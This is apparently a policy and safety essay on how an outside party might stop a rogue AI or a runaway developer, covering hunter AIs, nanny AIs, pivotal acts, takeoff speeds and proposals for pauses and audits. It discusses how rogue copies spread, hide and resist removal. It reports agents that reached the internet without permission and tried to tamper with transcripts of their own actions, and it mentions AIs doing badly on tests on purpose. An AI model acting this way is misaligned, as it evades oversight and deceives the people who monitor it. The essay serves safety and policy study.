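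The second tool, hunter/killer AI, would search each machine for the rogue AI and delete it. It must be able to break into computers and beat an opponent that adapts, and it must stay under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer suspects that being able to beat the rogue may be incompatible with staying under human control or sharing human aims. A restricted AI may lose to an unrestricted one, and removing its restrictions may produce a second rogue.

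### Can a controlled AI win?

How much human control slows the hunter depends on which of its actions people insist on approving. Suppose again that each rogue copy makes one new copy a day and that the hunter deletes copies after half a day on average, so their number falls quickly. If a person has to approve every deletion and this adds 12 hours, each copy survives for a day on average and makes one new copy before it is deleted. The number of copies then stays the same, and any further delay lets it grow.

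People could instead approve a rule in advance, such as permission to delete any file that matches Pell's weights. This would take almost no time, and it would limit the damage if the hunter misbehaved. The rule would stop working once the copies had changed their own weights. The hunter would then have to decide what counted as a descendant of Pell's system, and it could mistakenly delete a hospital's legitimate model.

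Vermeer thinks the hunter might make up for these restrictions with a large advantage in computing power, provided that capability really depends on it. The hunter can have whole data centres, while the rogue AI has to steal computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences.

Suppose the hunter has 100 times as much computing power as the rogue AI, but its restrictions cut its effectiveness to a tenth. If effectiveness rises in proportion to computing power, the hunter is still ten times as effective as the rogue AI. But if hunters get in one another's way as researchers do in Jones's model, with λ at 0.5, the extra computing power makes the hunter only ten times as effective before restrictions, and the restrictions cancel that advantage.

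The hunter can use its chips in a data centre to analyse network traffic and plan attacks, but it still has to get into each infected machine. A government has another advantage here, which may matter more than chips, because it can ask hosting companies for access or obtain court orders, as the police did against Emotet. The rogue AI has to find a flaw in every machine it enters.

Both advantages depend on first taking the large data centres away from the rogue AI. If officials cut the power at known sites before sending a restricted hunter after the scattered copies, the hunter has a reasonable chance. Its chances would be much worse if the rogue AI still had data centres, or had become so much better than the hunter that extra chips made little difference.

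A hunter would also be hard to switch off during a fight. Most safety plans assume that people can pause an AI if it starts to behave suspiciously. Carlsmith notes that this may not be safe if the AI is fighting a war, because the enemy can take advantage of the pause. If Harrow's hunter began opening accounts that nobody had authorised, officials would have to choose between leaving it running and giving Pell's copies time to multiply. The hunter might also be their main source of information about the fight.

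Vermeer suggests combining the measures by releasing the hunters first, then shutting down the internet to keep any survivors from spreading. The order matters because the shutdown would also cut the hunters off from machines they had not yet reached.

### The AI Nanny

Older proposals would put a leading AI in charge before any rogue system appeared. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a system somewhat more intelligent than people to watch over the world while they worked out how to create something better. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing dangerous technologies, reducing disease and scarcity, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, quickly increasing its own intelligence,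 or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

He starts from the claim that nobody can halt technological progress. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources, and governments become less able to watch them all. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit. He prefers a temporary nanny because he considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also discusses a nanny that would prevent runaway progress forever.

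Goertzel accepts that installing the AI nanny would require either great cooperation between governments or one party acting without permission. He doesn't expect the nanny to become a dictator, because greed and the corrupting effect of power are features of human psychology, and an AI designed to pursue fixed goals would have no reason to replace those goals. He has no complete answer to the worry that it might misunderstand its goals and then resist correction. The nanny would have instructions to stay open to the possibility that it was mistaken, but it might misunderstand those instructions too.

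*Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. Goertzel had in mind systems with explicitly written goals, and admitted that control might be harder if the designers poorly understood how their system represented things. The objection is stronger today because current language models are much closer to the poorly understood kind of system.

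Banning the nanny from rapid self-improvement makes it more predictable, but also less able to stop an AI that is improving rapidly. The nanny's capability stays nearly fixed while the challenger's grows, so even a large lead would soon run out. Goertzel compares the nanny to an intelligent person who supervises a room full of chimpanzees and can easily see what they are making. The comparison fails if one of the chimpanzees is about to become as intelligent as the supervisor. A nanny would therefore have to prevent self-improvement from starting, which is why the proposal includes so much surveillance.

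### Pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His best-known example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He meant this to illustrate how much power the act would take and did not recommend it as a plan.

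Yudkowsky also argued that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that nothing an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous would be enough to stop every other developer. This is a more pessimistic form of Vermeer's dilemma, applied to a bigger task. Harrow wants to stop one system that is behind it, and a restricted AI might manage that even if it could never stop every developer. The difference shrinks with time because Pell's methods survive and other companies can rediscover them. If Harrow also means to stop every later attempt, it is planning a pivotal act carried out in stages.

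The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to such plans in 2022, largely because of the harm they would do before anyone carried them out. A company that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives its rivals good reason to fear it, which is likely to make them hurry and less likely to share safety research or accept joint rules. The plan would also cause distrust inside the company, since employees might disagree about whether anyone should have such power. Critch thought supporters wrongly assumed that because the world needed a large change, a single AI developer had to force it through. Governments and other institutions could bring about strict controls on computer hardware, for example, with AI helping to make the case for them.

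His alternative is slower, and Yudkowsky doubts that governments would act in time. But Critch's objection also applies to an outsider with more modest aims. If Harrow openly builds a hunter, Pell's managers have an extra reason to speed up their system and hide copies of it, even if they had not planned to.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects many AI systems to exist side by side and thinks good AIs will defeat bad ones, much as the police deal with criminals. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise includes the theses that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection is more important than prevention.

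LeCun's comparison works if the good AIs have more resources and if attackers have no great advantage over defenders. The first condition seems likely at the start, since governments and large companies own most of the world's computing power. The second is uncertain. The police can usually arrest a murderer only after the murder, and society survives because one murderer can kill only a few people. If a single AI attack could do irreversible damage to the whole world, having more good AIs would not help much if they could respond only afterward.

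The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, and in 2026 it was mixed. In the joint British and American tests, the best models succeeded at turning browser flaws into working attacks, which is a large gain for attackers. But these flaws were already known, and installing a patch protects a browser from them however clever the attacker is. AI therefore gives defenders less time to install patches, and can help them only if they use it to work faster too.

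The owners of cheap household devices, where small models may soon be able to spread, rarely think about security. Even well-run companies can be slow to react. OpenAI's escaped models, for example, went unchecked for four days. A good AI elsewhere would have helped only if someone had assigned it to keep watch and authorized it to act.

It is not obvious whether an outsider should want AI to favour attackers or defenders. Rogue copies are attackers when they break into new machines, but then they become defenders, and the outsider has to break in to remove them. If AI mainly helps attackers, the copies spread easily, but the outsider can also reach them easily. If AI mainly helps defenders, the copies find fewer places to hide but are much harder to remove from the ones they have. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI might strengthen the machines it has taken over to keep other programs out.

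The outsider would do best if it could strengthen defences before the rogue AI spread, while keeping a back door for itself. Governments have wanted such back doors for decades. Security specialists usually oppose them because someone else may find them, and a capable AI would be unusually good at searching for them.

### Hardening society in advance

Even if nobody can be sure of beating a rogue AI, people could limit the damage it can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence has to obey mathematics and physics, and that engineers can build defences on those limits. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, they move their encryption keys offline, block radio signals, adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers,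 and finally use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, AIvan can learn nothing from the coded message except its length, however intelligent it becomes.

AIvan might instead persuade a person to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion often fails and may expose the AI, and that a system can require several people to approve each action. If AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and each guard decides independently, its chance of persuading three is 0.8%. But if one forged order from their commander would fool them all, the second and third guards add little protection.

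Perfect protection may be impossible, so the aim is to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect. An outsider could use the extra time to find a rogue AI, which might, for example, need three months rather than a weekend to break into a power grid.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the RAND researchers for relying on safeguards that people have already defeated. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian machines that had no connection to the internet. Repeated security reviews could also take years, which is too long for a fast takeoff. A successful defence would have to cover a wide range of targets, from nuclear and biological weapons to water supplies and self-driving cars. An AI might need to exploit only one of them to kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission.

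Some of this criticism is too sweeping. A safeguard that failed once in Iran may still stop most attacks, and the mathematical guarantee of a one-time pad holds even though people sometimes mishandle keys. But the number of targets is a serious problem. A rogue AI can also encrypt its messages, and good encryption would keep Harrow's hunter from reading them however many data centres Harrow owned.

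Despite its criticism, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports hardening because the same precautions would work against a rogue AI, a terrorist with an open model, or a company trying to seize power. For example, extra locks on a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses help even if nobody has correctly guessed which AI will misbehave. Such precautions would also offer some protection from the outside party and the AI it uses to stop the first one.

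### What the outsider becomes if it wins

Some ways of stopping a challenger give the outsider little power over anyone else. If a court orders Pell to shut down and the police cut its electricity, the government has used authority it already had within its own borders. A hunter that can enter computers in a dozen countries, recognise a chosen target and delete it gives the outsider more power over others, because changing the target would turn it into a weapon against a rival company, a foreign government or a newspaper.

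A company that can defeat each rival separately still lacks a decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals can join forces. Suppose power adds up, and Harrow has 10 units, Pell has 6 and four other companies have 3 each. Harrow can defeat any one of them, but together they have 18. If Harrow defeats Pell and keeps Pell's chips, weights and staff, it will have 16 units against the remaining 12 and be stronger than all the others combined, perhaps without having intended it.

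If someone destroys Pell's resources or divides them among the other companies, Harrow still has 10 units and remains weaker than the rest combined. So what happens to the defeated system's resources can matter as much as who defeats it. But destroying chips wastes a lot of money, and Harrow could plausibly claim that it needs them to hunt for the remaining copies.

*The Polarity Problem* suggests that worlds with several powerful AIs tend to be safer than worlds with one. This gives an outsider a reason to hesitate before removing its strongest competitor, but the reason is weak if that competitor is already rogue. Leaving the rogue AI in place might limit Harrow's power, but it would also leave a dangerous AI at large.

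Other countries would react before seeing how the winner behaved. According to IAPS, China might fear that an American superintelligence could end Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power. An American promise to use the hunter only against rogue AIs would do little to calm this fear unless China could verify it. To verify the promise, China would have to inspect the hunter closely enough to know what it could attack, and might learn how to build one in the process.

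The winner's own citizens also have reason to worry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would undermine liberal democracy and make great-power war and loss of control more likely. According to the paper, the assumption that makes the race attractive, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes it extremely dangerous. Elections and courts restrain a government partly because it needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A government that could use an AI to disable any opponent would need less of that cooperation.

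Harrow's managers could promise to retire the hunter once the last copy was gone, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained, and the need to watch for a restart would give the managers a permanent reason to keep the hunter. Goertzel's 200-year limit on his AI nanny is also a weak safeguard, because only the nanny would have the power to enforce it.

It would be better to divide control of the hunter before releasing it. Several governments could each hold part of the key needed to run it, and permission could expire every few days unless they all renewed it. This would slow the hunter less than approving each deletion, but any one government could end the hunt by refusing to renew, even while copies of the target were still spreading. The hunter would also have to be unable to run without the key. If Harrow kept a spare copy that didn't need the key, the other governments would have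 to trust Harrow not to use it.

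## What does this imply for how a takeoff unfolds and when to intervene?

Governments would need months to agree on how to divide control of a hunter, and Harrow may not have that long. How long it has depends partly on how capability leads change during a takeoff. People were arguing about this long before anyone had built a capable AI, and their answers imply very different advice for an outsider.

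### Do leads grow or shrink?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two extremes. In a local takeoff, a few secretive projects build AIs too different to use one another's improvements. One project finds a basic advance that lets its AI keep improving itself. Its nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but the gap soon grows so large that the leading AI can shut the competitor down. In a global takeoff, many projects build AIs similar enough to trade improvements. Most of each AI's improvements come from outside it, so no project gets far ahead.

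The two extremes differ mainly in how easily improvements spread. Human ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes did not pass between the species. Knowledge does spread between countries, which helps poorer ones catch up.

Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects very large returns from an AI improving itself. If he is right, an outsider's lead is worth little once the challenger makes the crucial discovery. If the outsider makes it first, it can stop anyone, but it then has the kind of power it feared the challenger would get. Yudkowsky also asks when events caused by an AI would start to outpace governments, which take weeks or months to react, and individuals, who take seconds or minutes. He expects AIs to eventually think extremely fast, so a strategy that relies on people reacting to them could work only for a limited time.

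That time could end abruptly, as his account of the first nuclear reactor suggests. When Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in 1942, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had sustained the same rate of multiplication, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Training runs and chip factories may slow AI growth in a similar way. If a developer found a way around the slowest step, such as by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, growth could become too fast to control without any large jump in capability beforehand. An outsider should therefore watch how long the slowest step takes as well as how well the models score.

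The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in this debate, expects gains to be spread over many parties. As Yudkowsky understands his view, any single AI would be insignificant beside an economy of billions of people, so for some time most progress would come from the world's combined research. An outsider would then have little reason to stop one project and would achieve little by stopping it. If a hundred equal projects share their improvements, removing one leaves 99% of the research in place. The outsider's lead would also be small, because everyone would be buying from everyone else. A global takeoff could still be fast, and Hanson has predicted that the world economy could come to double in between a month and a year.

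The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since become the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so an outsider would have plenty of warning. On this view, the best AI at any time has near-equals, and several of them together could restrain one that began to pull ahead.

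Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, which is too high for an outsider to plan only for the gradual case. World output is also a poor warning sign of recursive self-improvement, because a company could speed up its research tenfold for several months before it sold anything that affected economic statistics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think their effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to test drugs. A challenger would therefore need a long time to turn its lead into power, which would give an outsider more time to intervene than the growth of capability suggests. Kapoor and colleagues also expect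 highly capable models to remain widely available, so stopping one developer would not prevent others from gaining a dangerous ability. They would put more effort into making society resilient.

The argument that slow institutions will hold back AI is stronger for a company selling a product than for a rogue AI. A hospital has to decide to adopt a new system, but a rogue AI can break into the hospital's computers without anyone adopting it. Slow institutions also hold back the outside party, which may need a court order, a budget and an agreement with another government before it can act.

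In 2026 the leading AI laboratories sell their tools widely but keep their best models to themselves, so the industry has features of both of Yudkowsky's extremes.

Researchers also disagree about how strong the feedback is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for *r*, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, calculates that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The data cannot yet settle the disagreement, because the 90% range for *r* extends well below 1 in two of the three fields that Chan and colleagues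 rely on.

### A challenger that expects to be stopped

These forecasts mostly leave out how the challenger responds when it learns that someone may try to stop it. Yudkowsky points out that the uranium in a reactor won't try to push a control rod back out. An AI might resist being stopped, and so might the people who run it.

The challenger could hide, and AI agents have already shown some of the behaviour this would require. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another, and some of them went on to hack Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. A company can hide its progress more easily, by using its best system only internally or by splitting a large research programme into parts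 that each fall below a reporting threshold.

The challenger could also hurry. If Pell's managers hear that inspectors will arrive in six weeks, they might stop serving customers and give all the company's chips to research. If this doubles the computing power available for research and λ is 0.5, research runs 41% faster. A system that was doubling in capability every month would become about 3.9 times as capable before the inspectors arrived, instead of 2.6 times. It would then be more dangerous than if the inspectors had come without warning.

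Bargaining would be better for both sides, because a fight would destroy chips and other things they both value. Pell might accept a slower pace and regular inspections in return for a share of Harrow's profits. But Pell is getting stronger, so a deal that suits it today may look poor in two months, when it has less reason to fear Harrow. Harrow can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept a promise that Pell has reason to keep only while it is weak. Pell would have to give up something it could not easily take back, for example by moving its chips to a site that a third party controls. The challenger has most reason to make such an offer while the outsider can still clearly win, but that is also when the outsider is least likely to feel that it needs one.

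An outsider trying to prevent a winner-take-all race could help bring one about. Laboratories that fear intervention will publish and sell less, and small ones may give up if governments impose strict controls. Yudkowsky lists both secrecy and a small number of projects among the conditions for a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead of the rest. Improvements would spread more slowly, and a project that did break away would have fewer near-equals to restrain it. Yudkowsky thinks the balance between a local takeoff and a more widely shared one might be close enough for policy to tip it.

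### Acting early on weak evidence

An outsider that expects the challenger to hide or hurry has reason to act at the first sign of danger, but most early alarms would probably be false. For example, suppose research has suddenly sped up at 100 laboratories, five of which have systems that will get out of control. If a warning sign appears at 90% of the dangerous laboratories and 10% of the harmless ones, it will appear on average at 4.5 dangerous laboratories and 9.5 harmless ones. An outsider that acts whenever it sees the sign will therefore be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

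The outside party could wait a month for a second, independent sign that is equally reliable. It would then be right 81% of the time when it acted, but it would miss 19% of the dangerous systems instead of 10%. A challenger whose capability doubles every month would also be twice as capable by then.

Each false alarm also shows other developers which signs to conceal and gives officials a reason to hesitate the next time. If each one made officials take a week longer to decide, two would use up more than half of the 24 days that a four-month lead lasts against a challenger that doubles every month.

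The outsider's first response should therefore be mild enough that being wrong two times out of three is acceptable. An unannounced inspection would meet that standard, and a one-week halt to a single research project might too. A mild response can also produce better evidence, since a company with nothing to hide will usually find it easier to let inspectors in than one whose managers have lost control of their system.

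Officials also need to decide faster than the system changes. If Pell completes a round of improvement every two weeks and officials take a month to decide what to do, Pell will have replaced the system twice by the time they decide. The rules for a halt therefore need to be in place while a round still takes several months, when many people will still think them unnecessary.

### A leader that pauses for three months

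The outsider may also have doubts about its own AI. Suppose Harrow is worried about its newest model and stops work on more capable ones for three months while it tests the model and improves its controls. Its closest follower is four months behind, which is about the recent gap between the best open and closed models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months, so in this example both companies normally double their capability at that rate.

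| What Harrow does | What the follower does | Where Harrow stands afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Doubles every 4.5 months | Four months ahead, 85% more capable |
| Pauses for three months | Doubles every 4.5 months | One month ahead, 17% more capable |
| Works at half speed for six months | Doubles every 4.5 months | One month ahead, 17% more capable |
| Pauses for three months | Doubles every 2.25 months | Behind, with the follower 36% more capable |
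| Pauses for three months | Pauses too | Four months ahead, 85% more capable |

Running at half speed for six months uses up as much of the lead as stopping completely for three. The slowdown gives Harrow's safety staff twice as long, but the models they have to test keep changing. If the follower is growing twice as fast as Harrow expected, it catches up after two months. Harrow then has to choose between ending its pause early and letting a less careful company lead.

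The pause reduces Harrow's lead more if growth is faster than exponential. Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which implies a growth exponent of about 1.4. This λ is suspiciously high, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But if both companies had fully automated their research and followed this law, Harrow would be about 1.5 times as capable as its follower nine months after the pause ended. Without the pause, it would have been nearly nine times as capable by the same date. A responsible leader would find it hard to give up that larger lead, and its investors would be even more reluctant.

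However, pausing would shorten Harrow's lead over Pell only slightly. Harrow's one-year lead lasted 73 days in the earlier calculation, and it still lasts 61 days if Harrow stops improving altogether, because Pell is growing so much faster. Harrow would probably gain more by using its staff and chips to investigate Pell and help officials prepare than by continuing to improve. The leader's dilemma is therefore most severe when its rival is nearly equal and growing at a similar pace.

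A pause may also make later growth faster. If Harrow keeps buying chips but stops improving its software, it will restart with more hardware and plenty of room to improve the software. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that an AI running inefficiently on a lot of hardware might gain more from better algorithms. He was discussing people who deliberately build a slow AI to give themselves time to react, but the same concern applies to a company in this position.

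### Proposals for keeping the window open

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the broadest attempt so far to say what governments should do about an intelligence explosion. They argue that governments have to prepare before one begins, because progress would then be too fast for normal policymaking. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern deep learning, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The company staff signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

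They first propose making automated research visible. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Governments might also place auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at power plants. A resident auditor could notice a change that a periodic report would miss. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, so a regulator receiving annual reports might have seen only one of those figures.

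The paper also asks governments to consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. This would help an outsider by stopping the challenger from growing faster than the outsider can respond. If a rule kept both Harrow and Pell from doubling more than once every six months, Harrow's lead would stay at one year.

The limit would need a reliable measure of capability, though. METR's estimate for Anthropic had too wide a range for an official to tell whether the company was complying with a limit of twice the old pace. A limit on scores would also give a company, or its AI, a reason to do badly on tests. Regulators could instead limit the computing power used for research, which is easier to measure, but better software would let companies do more with the same amount.

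Other measures would require less precision. Data-centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, which would let a regulator stop Pell's experiments without cutting off its customers. Developers might have to test automated research systems on isolated networks, so the systems could not send their weights elsewhere. Countries could share information about incidents, run war games, and state whether and how they would deter one another from rapidly expanding automated research. Stating this would make a government less likely to cross a rival's red line by accident, but a challenger would also learn how much it could do without provoking a response.

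The paper recommends that governments write and maintain emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, including a loss of control. Experience with pandemics suggests that they may not follow through. According to *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since 2009, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations. A report published just before COVID-19 put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year for most countries. Voters seem to reward spending on relief more than on preparation, but an intelligence explosion might leave no time for relief.

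In June 2026, Anthropic made a narrower proposal that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. Anthropic said it expected to pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and could prove it. This matches the last row of the table in the example above, where the pause delays progress but Harrow keeps its whole lead.

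The company compared the task with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It noted that such systems, and the trust they require, took decades to build. Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is roughly right, the first agreements will have to work with poor verification.

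### Could anyone enforce such limits?

Critics of Anthropic's call doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, rivals and governments would have to accept the same limits without a treaty requiring it, and the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce. The infrastructure's size also has advantages, since large data centres are hard to hide.

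Imperfect enforcement of a pause might be enough for a leader. Suppose inspectors can find any large project but would miss one that used a tenth of a normal laboratory's computing power. With λ at 0.5, that secret project would progress at 32% of the normal pace, or about 1.9 months of progress during a six-month pause. A leader who joined the pause four months ahead would still be about two months ahead of the cheater when it ended. A lead therefore lets a company accept weaker verification than its followers can, at least while cheaters depend on large amounts of computing power. This might not hold if a challenger had already found a much better method that it could use at a small hidden site.

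The Internet Governance Project (2026) has published research disputing that recursive self-improvement in software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Even if it is right, a system could be dangerous to others long before it became all-powerful. But the objection affects how much a government should be willing to sacrifice. An inspector at each leading laboratory is a modest precaution against an uncertain danger, whereas a long worldwide halt would delay medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues also want policymakers to weigh that delay.

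### Would the limits protect market leaders?

Anthropic called for the option to pause while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). A pause that froze every developer's position would have suited a company near the front. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that people who warn of a danger can be sincere but mistaken. In any case, a company's motives are weak evidence of whom a particular rule would help.

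The form of the limit matters more. If every laboratory may improve by at most 20% each quarter, a follower half as capable as the leader can never catch up while both comply. If no laboratory may exceed a fixed level of capability, the leader has to stop there, and the followers can catch up. An outsider hoping to stop a challenger would prefer the first rule because it preserves the outsider's lead, while competitors, customers and foreign governments would have good reason to prefer the second. Chan and colleagues warn of a worse possibility, in which a government uses badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours.

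Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that this would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He does not want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that does should be willing to accept such a rule.

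The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. The second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one and become the leader, and a third laboratory could then do the same with the new leader's model. The rule would prevent any one company from using its best model for its own research for long, which is how a single project would get far ahead of the others. But it would also let the challenger use the outsider's best research tool. If Harrow had followed the rule, Pell could have used Harrow's model to speed up its own system from the beginning, and Harrow would have had a much smaller lead with which to stop it.
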